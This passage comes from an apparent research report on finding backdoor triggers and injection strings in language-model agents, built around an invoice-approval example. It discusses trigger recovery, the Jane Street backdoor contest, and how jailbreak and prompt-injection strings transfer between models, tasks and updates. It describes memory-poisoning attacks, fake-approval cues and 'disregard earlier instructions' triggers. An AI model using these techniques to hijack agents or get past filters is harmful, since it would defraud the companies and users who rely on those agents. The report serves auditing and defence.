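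where $x$ is any text in the invoice note and $\tau$ is a chosen threshold, such as 50%.

An attacker needs only one text from $A$ that works on real invoices. One is also enough for an auditor trying to show that the agent has a backdoor, if a clean copy doesn't respond to it. But an auditor who wants to know whether anyone has already used the backdoor needs the planted phrase, because searching last year's invoices for a substitute will probably find nothing. Someone repairing the agent has to deal with all of $A$, since blocking only the planted phrase leaves the substitutes working.

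Some texts in $A$ may have nothing to do with the backdoor. These invented results show how often the agent skips approval with different texts in the note:

| Text in the note | Suspect agent | Clean copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 5% | 5% |
| The planted phrase | 90% | 5% |
| Part of the planted phrase | 70% | 5% |
| A claim that a manager has approved the payment | 85% | 80% |

Comparing the two agents shows that the manager's supposed approval would fool almost any agent, but not which of the other two texts the attacker planted. The planted phrase has the higher rate here, but a search can find a substitute that works better than the original.

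### Fragments and near-copies

Backdoors often respond to more than the planted trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of the trigger, a single punctuation mark was sometimes enough to activate the smallest model's backdoor. Other models responded to text similar in meaning to the trigger. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so an auditor can't easily predict which substitutes will work.

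The planted trigger in these tests had five tokens, and the Llama models often responded to three or more of them. There are $10 + 5 + 1 = 16$ ways to choose at least three of the five tokens, ignoring order. If all 16 work, a filter that looks for the complete trigger blocks only one of them.

Microsoft's scanner often returned a working trigger that differed from the original. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, the recovered triggers had an average similarity to the originals of 1.00 for Phi-4-mini but 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B, even though the scanner detected 10 of the 12 Llama backdoors. In the insecure-code test, it recovered all or much of the trigger in four of six models. In a fifth, it found text that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

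Bullwinkel and colleagues count that text as a sign of the backdoor. But they compared the code only with what the same model writes without the text, so the result doesn't rule out that the text would make any model write worse code. Testing the text on a copy of the model without the backdoor would help settle this.

In some cases there may be no exact string to recover. Khilar notes that training a model on one trigger plausibly makes close variants work too, and calls what his method finds a "trigger-equivalent token". For one type of backdoor in the ToxScreen benchmark, Hughes and colleagues trained models on various titles and names for an American politician, then tested the backdoor with a form of his name that never appeared in the training data. Here the attacker has planted a meaning that different strings can express.

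### Jailbreaks that look like triggers

Researchers had trouble recovering exact triggers well before these experiments. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition to find triggers planted in language models. According to Khilar, gradient-based searches on Pythia, a family of open models, reached a recall (how much of the planted triggers a search recovers) of about 0.16. Randomly sampling sentences worked about as well. The organisers suggested using the differences between a fine-tuned model and the original, but didn't pursue the idea.

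Hughes and colleagues' benchmark helps explain why gradient searches go wrong. Some of its backdoors make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The researchers searched for the trigger with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly uses gradients to choose replacements that make a target reply more likely. They optimised a five-token suffix to make the model start by agreeing to help.

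Many strings can elicit the target behaviour without a backdoor, and GCG found only general-purpose jailbreaks of this kind. In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a second version of GCG, which also rewarded changes to the model's internal representation of refusal, found more effective jailbreaks but no planted triggers.

A third method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. It uses the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the model's gradients change:

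$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \theta_i\, \partial \theta_j}$$

Here $f$ is a measure of the model's output, in this case its tendency to refuse, and $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are two of its weights. The method estimates how much each token in a list changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. Hughes and colleagues expected a jailbreak to make refusal less likely but still dependent on those weights, and a planted trigger to remove that dependence. They combined this estimate with the strength of the refusal.

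The comparison between 42% and 0% probably exaggerates the advantage of using curvature, because the third method chooses among single tokens while GCG has to build a five-token suffix. One of the benchmark's main triggers is a single token, which a five-token suffix can contain but never match exactly. Even so, the result suggests that a trigger and a jailbreak with the same visible effect can work differently inside the model.

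A searcher who sees only text can't measure that difference. In a ranking of tokens by attack success rate, many worked nearly as well as the planted ones, and in one Qwen model the planted trigger was around the middle. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating this broad vulnerability as a warning sign in itself. The sign is useful, but crude fine-tuning might also weaken a model's refusals without any attacker.

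A jailbreak may be of little help in repairing a backdoored model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compared the internal changes caused by an unknown planted trigger, a second trigger planted by the defenders, and a GCG jailbreak suffix. It used 16 examples in which all three produced replies with similar meanings. The changes caused by the two planted triggers were more similar to each other than to those caused by the suffix, especially in the middle and later layers. The sample is small, but the result suggests that training a model to resist the suffix could leave the backdoor largely intact.

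Training against known bad inputs (adversarial training) can also make backdoors harder to detect, as it did in 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Recovering part of the true trigger doesn't necessarily show where to repair the model, either. Khilar's method identifies trigger tokens from changes in certain weights, but when he restored all of those weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

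### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026, Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and in a smaller warm-up model. Contestants could download all the weights. Few people could run the large models at home, so Jane Street also provided an interface to them that returned both replies and activations. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a contestant's account, describes the interface as sometimes slow and limited by a daily quota. Contestants had much more access than a typical customer, but some could not afford to make full use of it.

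*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises the results the organisers published after the contest. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, and three found the complete trigger and behaviour for the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two.

The planted trigger for the warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, which made it write out the golden ratio in words. Jane Street said that the trigger was broader than intended and often fired on general mentions of pi. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that asking about the digits of other constants also produced the golden ratio, as did asking for a large number of digits followed by the word "banana". So many prompts worked that its author believed for a while that he hadn't found the right trigger.

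He had found the behaviour before the trigger. Contestants compared the model's weights, $W$, with those of the public model it came from, $W_{\text{base}}$, and exaggerated the difference:

$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W - W_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the warm-up model itself. With $\alpha$ around 5, the altered model consistently wrote out the golden ratio without the trigger. Once contestants knew the output, they could guess that the trigger involved mathematics.

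Another team then used GCG to search for inputs that produced the golden ratio, and found working inputs of two, three, five and eight tokens (*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*). These worked well on their own but less well in front of ordinary questions, so the team repeated the search with sample questions attached and found two inputs that also worked on new questions. None of the listed inputs was the planted string of digits, but several contained words related to pi or digits, even though the search had started from random tokens. A substitute can therefore contain clues to the planted trigger, and an auditor could follow them up by testing related phrases.

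The first large model had a different kind of trigger, a starting board for the Game of Life drawn with two specific characters. When the model received such a board, it calculated the board's next state. The Game of Life is a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how a contestant discovered this on the last day, after making little progress with prompts and activations. He subtracted the original DeepSeek weights from the suspect model's weights and used singular value decomposition to break the difference into its main directions of change. He then looked for the tokens most closely aligned with these directions. In three early layers, many of the top tokens contained the characters used to draw the board. He gave them to Gemini, Google's language model, which guessed the Game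 of Life after a few rounds of testing.

He confirmed the guess with a few controls. The second large model didn't simulate the board, and the first stopped simulating it when he added an instruction before the grid or drew the grid with a different letter. So the trigger required a specific format but worked with more than one board. If it works with any 8 × 8 board, there are $2^{64}$ triggering inputs, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. That is too many to list, but a simple rule describes them, and someone repairing the model would need that rule.

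### Repeatable effects that weren't the backdoor

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes an effect that looked much more like a typical backdoor. The first large model was asked to write a function that checks a user's password. With no system prompt, it wrote code that compared hashed passwords, which are scrambled for safety. With a short system prompt that stated the year, it wrote code that stored and compared passwords as plain text.

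The effect seemed specific. It disappeared when he moved the line into the user's message or removed a colon. Of the five years he tried, all but 2026 produced the insecure code. A one-word greeting in the system prompt also produced it, but another unrelated word did not.

None of this was the planted backdoor. The model may have been almost equally likely to write either version of the function. If the interface nearly always returned the likelier version, small changes to the prompt could have switched the answer every time. Repeating the experiment would then confirm that the prompt mattered, but not that there was a backdoor. Running the same prompts on the original DeepSeek-V3 would have been a better test. His best candidate trigger for the second model failed a similar test because it also worked on the first.

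The team that searched with GCG did test the original DeepSeek model. It had noticed that exaggerating the weight changes made the large models repeat certain words endlessly, and for each backdoored model it found an input that caused such a loop without the exaggeration. GCG found no reliable inputs for these loops on the original model, and it did much worse when the team swapped the target words between the three backdoored models.

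These are good controls, but the candidate for the first model was still wrong, since that model's real behaviour was the Game of Life. The controls show that fine-tuning had made each model more prone to its own loop, but the loop could be a side effect of the training rather than something anyone intended. The team had doubts about its answer for the first model. It had used the same kind of weight analysis that revealed the Game of Life, but in the later layers it reported on, the prominent tokens concerned clean energy.

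### A claim to have solved everything

In March 2026, before the official answers were available, Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all four models. He later added a correction.

| Model | Kruger's proposed trigger | Official trigger | People who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | A persona based on sleeping or ancient beings | First 15 digits of pi | About 15 |
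| Large model 1 | A particular month and year | A Game of Life board | 3 |
| Large model 2 | A persona with a particular name | Not disclosed | None |
| Large model 3 | The same persona as for the warm-up model | Not disclosed | None |

Kruger's evidence for the three large models was that each refused to repeat a hateful sentence 100 times until he added his proposed trigger. He took this test from the 2024 research on sleeper agents, which had used a similar sentence, and called it a universal sign of the backdoors. For the first model, he tried six other months of the same year and the same month in three other years, and none had the same effect.

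In its update, Jane Street listed jailbreak-like behaviour as a common false positive. It also said that greeting the models as Claude made them claim to be Claude, which it called "a well documented behavior and not specific to our backdoors". Kruger accepted that this criticism applied to his submission and now attributes the results to the original model's tendency to play along with a role.

That explanation fits the personas better than the date, which doesn't give the model a role to play. The date may have been a chance finding, since Kruger had recorded more than 5,000 test results and large searches tend to produce such findings. This is more plausible because the trigger seemed so precise. A real date rule would often cover a range of dates, whereas a chance effect might well disappear when the month changes.

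His weight analysis had shown the right characters, but he dismissed them as noise. He focused instead on English words, including the name of a month, partly because the sleeper-agent research had used a date. Any auditor with a strong idea of what a backdoor should look like risks making the same mistake.

Kruger also says that exaggerating the weight changes would have revealed the Game of Life "unambiguously". *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* makes this doubtful. It reports that exaggerating the changes in the large models produced text in several languages and repeated words, and it doesn't report that the game appeared.

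### Whether the defender must know the behaviour

Kruger and the GCG team both had trouble telling which unusual behaviour was the one they were looking for. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. They say that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do, and they give two reasons.

Their first reason is that every language model contains many harmless rules that work like backdoors. If a prompt begins with an instruction to respond in Spanish, the model reliably changes its language, so a scanner that looks for any input feature that switches the model's behaviour will report the instruction. The scanner therefore needs some way to tell harmful rules from harmless ones.

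Comparing the agent with a clean copy of the model can remove many of these false alarms, because the clean copy also responds in Spanish when asked. But it can't remove all of them, since ordinary fine-tuning adds rules too. Suppose the company trained its invoice agent to skip approval for bills under 50 pounds. The original model doesn't have this rule, so the comparison would flag it along with the attacker's. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know the company's approval policy. A company is much more likely to know what its agent is supposed to do than what an attacker wanted.

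Their second reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. This may be true of the model's ordinary replies, but several methods have found traces elsewhere. Microsoft's scanner can propose triggers without knowing the behaviour, although judging them still requires a test for that kind of behaviour. Khilar's method reads trigger tokens from the weights without assuming that a backdoor exists, but it needs the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions for comparison. An attacker can also defeat it. When Khilar added the method's statistic as a training penalty, the method failed on both models he tested at every penalty strength, while the backdoors kept working perfectly.

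The Jane Street contest is also evidence against the stronger version of the argument. A defender's list of dangerous behaviours is unlikely to include playing the Game of Life, yet three people found that backdoor, although they knew that one existed. For the warm-up model, contestants discovered the behaviour from the weights and then used it to look for the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues' argument is much more convincing for a tester who has only an ordinary text interface and so can't inspect the weights or most of the other traces. The tester can check each payment against the company's approval policy without guessing the attacker's aim, but the check will reveal a backdoor only if one of the test invoices activates it.

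## How triggers vary across models and scenarios

A tester can write test invoices using triggers that other people have already found. If a security firm publishes a phrase that makes another company's payment agent skip approval, the tester can put it in an invoice note and check whether the agent being tested also skips approval. The likelihood of this working depends on transfer, which is how well a trigger found on one model or task works on another.

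Reports that a trigger "transfers" can make at least four different claims:

| Claim | What the searcher reuses | How to test it with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| The string works on another model | The exact text | Put the phrase in the same invoices, with a different model running the agent |
| The string works on another task | The exact text | Keep the model and put the phrase in an expense claim |
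| The search method works again | The procedure | Repeat the whole search on another agent and see whether it finds anything |
| The same kind of cue works | An idea, such as a false claim of prior approval | Write new text of the same kind |

A search method might succeed on every agent even if each phrase it finds works on only one of them, so the method's success across agents can be quite weak evidence that the phrases themselves transfer. A planted trigger should only transfer to models that contain its hidden rule, such as those built from the same weights or poisoned in a similar way.

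### The same string on another model

The idea of a universal trigger goes back to 2019, when Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find short, mostly nonsensical strings that make a model fail on many different inputs. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that adding a five-token string cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%. Such strings are called universal because they work on many inputs to one model, but the paper says that in some cases they also transfer easily between models.

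In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced the GCG search and reported strings that jailbroke several models, including ones they had not used in the search. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested on 13 open models whether a single string could work on almost any model. They ran GCG on the groups of models that had given Zou and colleagues their best results, and found three 20-token strings for each group. They measured how much each string increased the share of harmful requests that a model answered.

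The strings transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but not to others, such as OpenChat-3.5. Transfer was worst for models that developers had made safer with preference optimisation, which trains a model to give the replies that people prefer. For three of these models, the average increase was zero. Strings also did not transfer reliably between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

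Part of this failure comes from the search itself. Even when Meade and colleagues ran GCG on the larger Llama 2 model, the strings raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average, or one of the 25 requests they used. A string that barely works on the model it was optimized on is unlikely to work on another. A better search might find strings that transfer, and the researchers say they aren't claiming that none exist.

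They reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on both results because OpenAI could have patched the models or added filters without announcing it.

Work on prompt injection gives similarly mixed results. In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) searched for text that makes a model carry out an instruction hidden in a document. Each trigger has one part before the instruction and one after it, and can be used with different instructions. On the models they were made for, these triggers worked 91% of the time on average, at least twice as often as the best of 12 handwritten ones. But when the researchers tried the trigger made for OpenChat-3.5 on three other open models, it did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of them.

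Starting the search from a handwritten trigger instead of random tokens produced a trigger that was slightly less effective on OpenChat-3.5 but transferred better to the other open models, where it beat the handwritten triggers by 170%. The handwritten starting point was a plain English command to disregard earlier instructions. The search kept some of that meaning, which probably explains the better transfer, since every model tested understands English.

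*Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs* (Liang, Li and Yu, 2024) gives the most detailed figures for related models. It reports results for one trigger optimised for a Qwen model and another optimised for a Llama model. Each trigger surrounds the text that the attacker wants the model to output. The table shows how often the output matched that text exactly when the attacker used a trigger, and when the attacker used a handwritten request to ignore other instructions and output the text.

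| Model | Relation to the model used in the search | Optimised trigger | Handwritten trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 7B | Same model | 67.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Newer, same size | 48.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | Newer, larger | 44.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen-2 57B | Same generation, larger | 16.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen-2 72B | Same generation, larger | 12.9% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Same model | 54.1% | 11.9% |
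| Llama-3 8B | Older, same size | 27.0% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3 70B | Older, larger | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Same generation, larger | 22.4% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Newer, smaller | 13.3% | 11.0% |

The results depend on how strictly one defines success. Llama-3.1 70B often produced the attacker's text and then kept writing. Counting those runs as successes raises its success rate from 22.4% to 56.7%. The higher figure is more relevant for an agent whose software acts on the first complete command in the output and ignores the rest.

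The required output format also matters. On Llama-3 70B, when the task called for ordinary prose, the optimised trigger produced the exact text in 63.3% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the handwritten one. When the task called for JSON, a structured format that many agents use for tool calls, the handwritten trigger did better, at 25.3% compared with 19.4% for the optimised one.

### Why a string may stop working

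GCG chooses tokens, but an attacker usually sends text, which the target's tokeniser then splits. For example, one model's tokeniser might split the invented string "northdepotly" into "north", "depot" and "ly", and another's into "nor", "thde" and "potly". If the search relied on the effect of the token "depot", the second model never receives that token. Meade and colleagues couldn't optimise a single string on Llama 2 together with Gemma or Starling because these models use different tokenisers. But a shared tokeniser isn't enough, since strings didn't transfer reliably between the two Llama 2 models, which use the same one.

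Chat templates are another obstacle, because model families use different markers for the start of an instruction or a user's message. Pasquini and colleagues barred their search from using the exact markers, but every trigger it found for the two Mistral models still contained near-copies of them, and the OpenChat trigger contained text resembling part of OpenChat's template. There is no particular reason to expect a model with a different template to treat these near-copies as the start of an instruction.

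Shared training could help a string transfer. Liang and colleagues suggest that related models are trained on similar data and that newer ones may start from the weights of older ones. Inherited weights could explain why the newer 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was so susceptible. This explanation is less convincing for the 14-billion-parameter model, which was nearly as susceptible but whose weights can't simply have been copied from a model half its size.

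The handwritten trigger also worked less well on the two large Qwen-2 models than on the Qwen-2.5 models, so those two models may just resist injections better in general. Differences in transfer rates therefore don't directly measure how similar two models are.

### The same string on another task

The evidence is stronger that a string can work across tasks on one model, partly because researchers often optimise for this. Pasquini and colleagues combined tasks, documents and system prompts into about a million inputs, and drew the hidden instructions from a collection of about 50,000. They tested the triggers on 100 combinations held out of the search. Liang and colleagues used 5,000 examples for training and 800 others for testing, and placed their trigger at random points in the user's text.

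These tests used new examples from the same collections as the training data. They show that the triggers don't depend on one particular prompt, but are weaker evidence of how the triggers would work on an unfamiliar kind of task, such as one where an agent reads invoices and then makes a dozen tool calls.

Meade and colleagues tested a larger change of task, optimising strings on harmful requests from one collection and trying them on requests from five safety benchmarks. Most of the strings also worked on the new requests for models whose only training in refusal was fine-tuning on example replies. Without a string, some of these models had refused nearly all the harmful requests, so their ordinary behaviour was a poor guide to how easily a string could change it.

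Planted triggers can also carry over to new tasks. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned training data for sentiment and toxicity classification so that a two-word name changed the label. They then tested the models on classification tasks that were not in the training data. The name produced the wrong label in 89% of cases for both a Llama and a Qwen model and 99% for a Gemma model, compared with about 20% for a name they hadn't planted.

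The researchers poisoned each of the three models separately, so the results show that the same poisoning method worked three times, not that the name transferred between models. The new tasks also resembled the old ones, since the model still had to choose a label. A rule that makes the invoice agent skip approval might also apply to expense claims, but it has no obvious equivalent when the agent is writing a summary.

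### The same search on another target

The results for JailAgent, the memory attack by Mao and colleagues, are mainly evidence that a search method can succeed again on another model. JailAgent extracts new words from every request and builds new memory entries around them, so it doesn't carry a fixed string from one model to another. The table shows the share of runs in which human reviewers judged the attack successful. The first three datasets contain general questions for an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, and the other three contain questions about hospital records for a different agent.

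| Model running the agent | StrategyQA | MMLU | HotpotQA | MIMIC-III | eICU | TREQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 58% | 33% | 56% | 81% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 63% | 33% | 56% | 91% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 66% | 33% | 57% | 89% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 37% | 37% | 59% | 77% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 51% | 38% | 65% | 90% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 58% | 39% | 45% | 86% | 61% |

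JailAgent had some success in every test, but no model was consistently the easiest or hardest to attack. Gemini had the highest success rate on StrategyQA and the lowest on MIMIC-III. Llama had the lowest on StrategyQA and the second highest on MIMIC-III. Gemini's low rate on MIMIC-III is unlikely to be due to chance, since the dataset has 580 questions and the confidence interval for that rate is about 41% to 49%.

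These reversals don't show up in averages. Weighted by the number of questions, Gemini and GPT-3.5 Turbo both average about 64% on the hospital datasets, but on MIMIC-III the success rate is 45% with Gemini and 56% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini's average is about 18 points above its result on MIMIC-III and about 22 points below its result on eICU, so it would be a poor estimate for a hospital whose questions resembled those in either dataset.

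The paper's own overall score is even harder to interpret because it averages three measures of attack success with the agent's accuracy on its ordinary task and the share of tasks it completes. It therefore isn't a success rate, and attacks score higher when they don't disrupt the agent. JailAgent scores 63.1 for GPT-5 on the three sets of general questions, but an attack that never succeeded and left the agent's normal performance unchanged would still score about 30.

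Most of the difference between Gemini's results on MIMIC-III and eICU comes from how often the agent retrieved poisoned entries, which it did for 49% of the MIMIC-III questions and 92% of the eICU questions. On both datasets, the human-judged success rate was about 93% of the retrieval rate. Mao and colleagues don't explain why retrieval differed so much. The closeness of the competing entries in memory could be one reason, as it was in the document attacks by Chang and colleagues.

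For GPT-5 on MMLU, the paper reports that JailAgent improved on AgentPoison by about 22%. This is a relative increase in the retrieval rate, from 57.5% to 70.2%. The human-judged success rate rose from 54.6% to 65.8%. In a few other tests, JailAgent did slightly worse than its competitors. For example, with GPT-5 on MIMIC-III, BadChain succeeded in 57.6% of runs, compared with 56.7% for JailAgent.

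The tables also don't give a false trigger rate, which is how often the judges would have counted an ordinary run as a successful attack. This rate could vary between datasets. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on HotpotQA, the automated judge counted 35.6% of runs as successes, but only 34.8% retrieved a poisoned entry, so at least a few of the successes came from runs that retrieved none.

The *BrowseSafe++* search and Gray Swan's trained attacking system also succeeded against several models. *BrowseSafe++* revised its text for each task, so only the procedure carried over. With Gray Swan's system, the ability to write injections carried over, and it may remain useful after every individual text has stopped working.

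### The same kind of cue

Two triggers can exploit the same weakness with few tokens in common. Pasquini and colleagues ran their search twice on one Mistral model, changing only the random starting point. The resulting triggers had the same average score but shared only 5% of their tokens. A filter that blocked one would probably have missed the other.

The researchers found recurring patterns in triggers from several models. Many contained fragments of computer code that normally close a section or mark text as a comment. The researchers think these fragments make the model pay less attention to the text around the injected instruction. They used these patterns to write a new trigger by hand, leaving out imitation template markers because those differ between model families. The new trigger beat the 12 older handwritten ones on every model tested, and on the February 2024 version of GPT-4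 it succeeded about five times as often.

So a general pattern transferred where an exact string often had not. Adding an imitation of the Mistral models' template marker made the handwritten trigger somewhat less general, but about as effective on those models as the optimised triggers.

An auditor can use a pattern like this to decide what to test. If another company's agent accepted a false claim of prior approval, the auditor can write 20 differently worded versions of that claim and put each one in several invoices. This tests that kind of cue much better than running one published sentence 20 times.

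### In the request or in an observation

A trigger in the user's request reaches the model directly, but a trigger in a document or web page may not. Many systems split documents into short chunks and give the model only those that seem relevant to the request. If the system splits a trigger between two chunks, or doesn't select the chunk that contains it, the model can't respond to it.

Pasquini and colleagues measured this step separately. When documents were split into 500-character chunks, about 80% of their triggers reached the model intact along with the hidden instruction. If these triggers worked 91% of the time and the two steps were independent, the overall success rate would be about 73%. Handwritten triggers reached the model intact less often because many spanned several lines, and the software tended to split documents at line breaks. The researchers say their triggers are just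 as effective when a user types them in directly, so in this case the main disadvantage of putting a trigger in a document is that it may not reach the model intact.

A trigger's position can affect its success even when the model reads the trigger. Liang and colleagues found that placing their text near the end of the user's input could raise success by about 10 percentage points. In the earlier experiment on tool results, an injected instruction worked best in the first result. The findings don't conflict, because Liang and colleagues varied position within a single input, while the earlier experiment varied it across a sequence of tool calls.

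The software around the model may also check only some of the model's inputs. Mao and colleagues tested a filter that blocks requests containing improbable text. It lowered JailAgent's human-judged success with Llama on StrategyQA only from 48.9% to 48.5%. The filter doesn't examine the agent's memory, where JailAgent puts its poisoned text. A defence that randomly deletes words from the input reduced success to 45.4%.

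Typing an invoice phrase into a chat box is a poor first test because it changes the phrase's position and surrounding format as well as its source. The auditor should first test the phrase inside an attachment, then move it to the request while keeping everything else the same.

### Missing words and changed order

A planted phrase can also lose some of its effect if it is altered before it reaches the agent, for example because the payment system cuts off the end of a note. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained a Llama model with their two-word name as the only trigger, then tested the model on parts of that name.

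| Text added to the input | Wrong label |
|---|---|
| An unrelated name | about 20% |
| First word of the trigger | 42.7% |
| Second word of the trigger | 40.8% |
| Both words in the original order | 86.8% |

Each word alone raises the rate by just over 20 points. Together they raise it by about 67 points, about 23 more than the sum of their separate effects. Reversing their order made the trigger much less effective.

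Replacing one of the words with a similar one also weakened the trigger without disabling it. Training on several similar names made fragments of the trigger much more effective. When the researchers planted names close to the original in the model's internal representation of words, the first word alone worked 70.9% of the time. With more distant names, it worked 43% of the time, about the same as with a single trigger.

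The best way for a searcher to build up a phrase therefore depends on how the attacker trained the model. Testing single words would quickly reveal this trigger's words, because each one doubles the rate of wrong labels. But a searcher who then joined them in the wrong order might see little improvement and conclude that they didn't belong together. When two words each have an effect, testing them in both orders takes little work. A five-word phrase has 120 possible orders, which is still manageable if the searcher already knows the words.

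These tests used small models that choose between fixed labels. An agent has more chances to read the words in separate places, for example one in an invoice and the other in a supplier record. Sivapiromrat and colleagues report that a trigger can still work when a long stretch of text separates its words, so the searcher shouldn't assume they must be adjacent.

### After a model update

A known trigger sometimes still works after a model is updated. The trigger that Liang and colleagues made for Qwen-2 7B kept about 72% of its original success rate on the next Qwen version of the same size. But the trigger made for an earlier Llama model worked hardly any better than a handwritten request on Llama-3.2 3B, which is newer but also much smaller.

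Triggers may vary less between a model and its fine-tuned versions. Pasquini and colleagues made a trigger for Mistral-7B and tested it on five popular versions fine-tuned by other developers. Its success rate varied, but it always beat the best handwritten trigger. Wang and colleagues found that the rules planted in their backdoored agents can also survive fine-tuning.

These experiments all used open models, and the tests of Qwen, Llama and Mistral date from 2024. The provider of a closed model can change its weights, system prompt and filters at the same time. If the invoice phrase stops working after such an update, the customer can't tell which change caused it. The hidden rule might still be there, but a new filter might be removing the phrase before it reaches the model.

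A company that knows of a trigger should therefore keep the invoices that demonstrated it and rerun them after each update, with and without the phrase. If the success rate falls from 18 out of 20 to zero, the phrase has probably stopped working in that setting. The update may have blocked only the exact wording, so the company should also try close variants and repeat the original search before letting the agent make payments again.
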